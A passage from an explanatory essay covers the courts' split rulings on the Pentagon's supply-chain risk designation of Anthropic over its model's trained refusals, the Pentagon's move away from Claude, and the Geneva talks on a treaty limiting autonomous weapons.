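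Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and two courts reached different conclusions about it. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, so the Pentagon reasonably feared that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one of the majority judges called the technology "a fundamental black box" at an earlier hearing.

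The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company for openly building safety limits into its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

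Anthropic's refusal hurt the company much more than it hurt the Pentagon. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that officials were moving to other advanced models tuned for military use. Replacing Claude took about seven months from the refusal, whereas another man picked up Kiebach's carbine in a moment. Seven months might have been decisive if the government had needed Claude to put down an uprising, but Claude kept working in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. By 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war activities.

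Nobody is known to have asked Claude to take part in an atrocity, so the case can't show whether a model would refuse one. It does show that a government may treat trained refusal as a product defect and look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did. Trained refusal also moves the power to refuse from thousands of soldiers to a few companies. A government can replace or pressure a company more easily than a whole army, and the company's leaders are no more accountable to the public than the soldiers were.

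### The United Nations talks

A treaty could limit autonomous weapons regardless of what their makers want. Diplomats have discussed one in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. In 2023 the convention's members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The members left open whether the agreement would be binding.

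The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Red Cross wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. It argues that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and that commanders cannot be held responsible for attacks they could not foresee.

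Russia and India have opposed a binding treaty. Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough, and India has called new law premature. The United States has also favoured non-binding rules and, like Arkin, has argued that automation can make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. The group works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement. Most governments want to go further. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

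Even a strong agreement in Geneva would leave out the use that most worries Amodei and Forethought. The convention covers wars between states and, for members that have accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars. The amendment expressly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so the convention would not cover a government's use of armed drones against a crowd of its own citizens.
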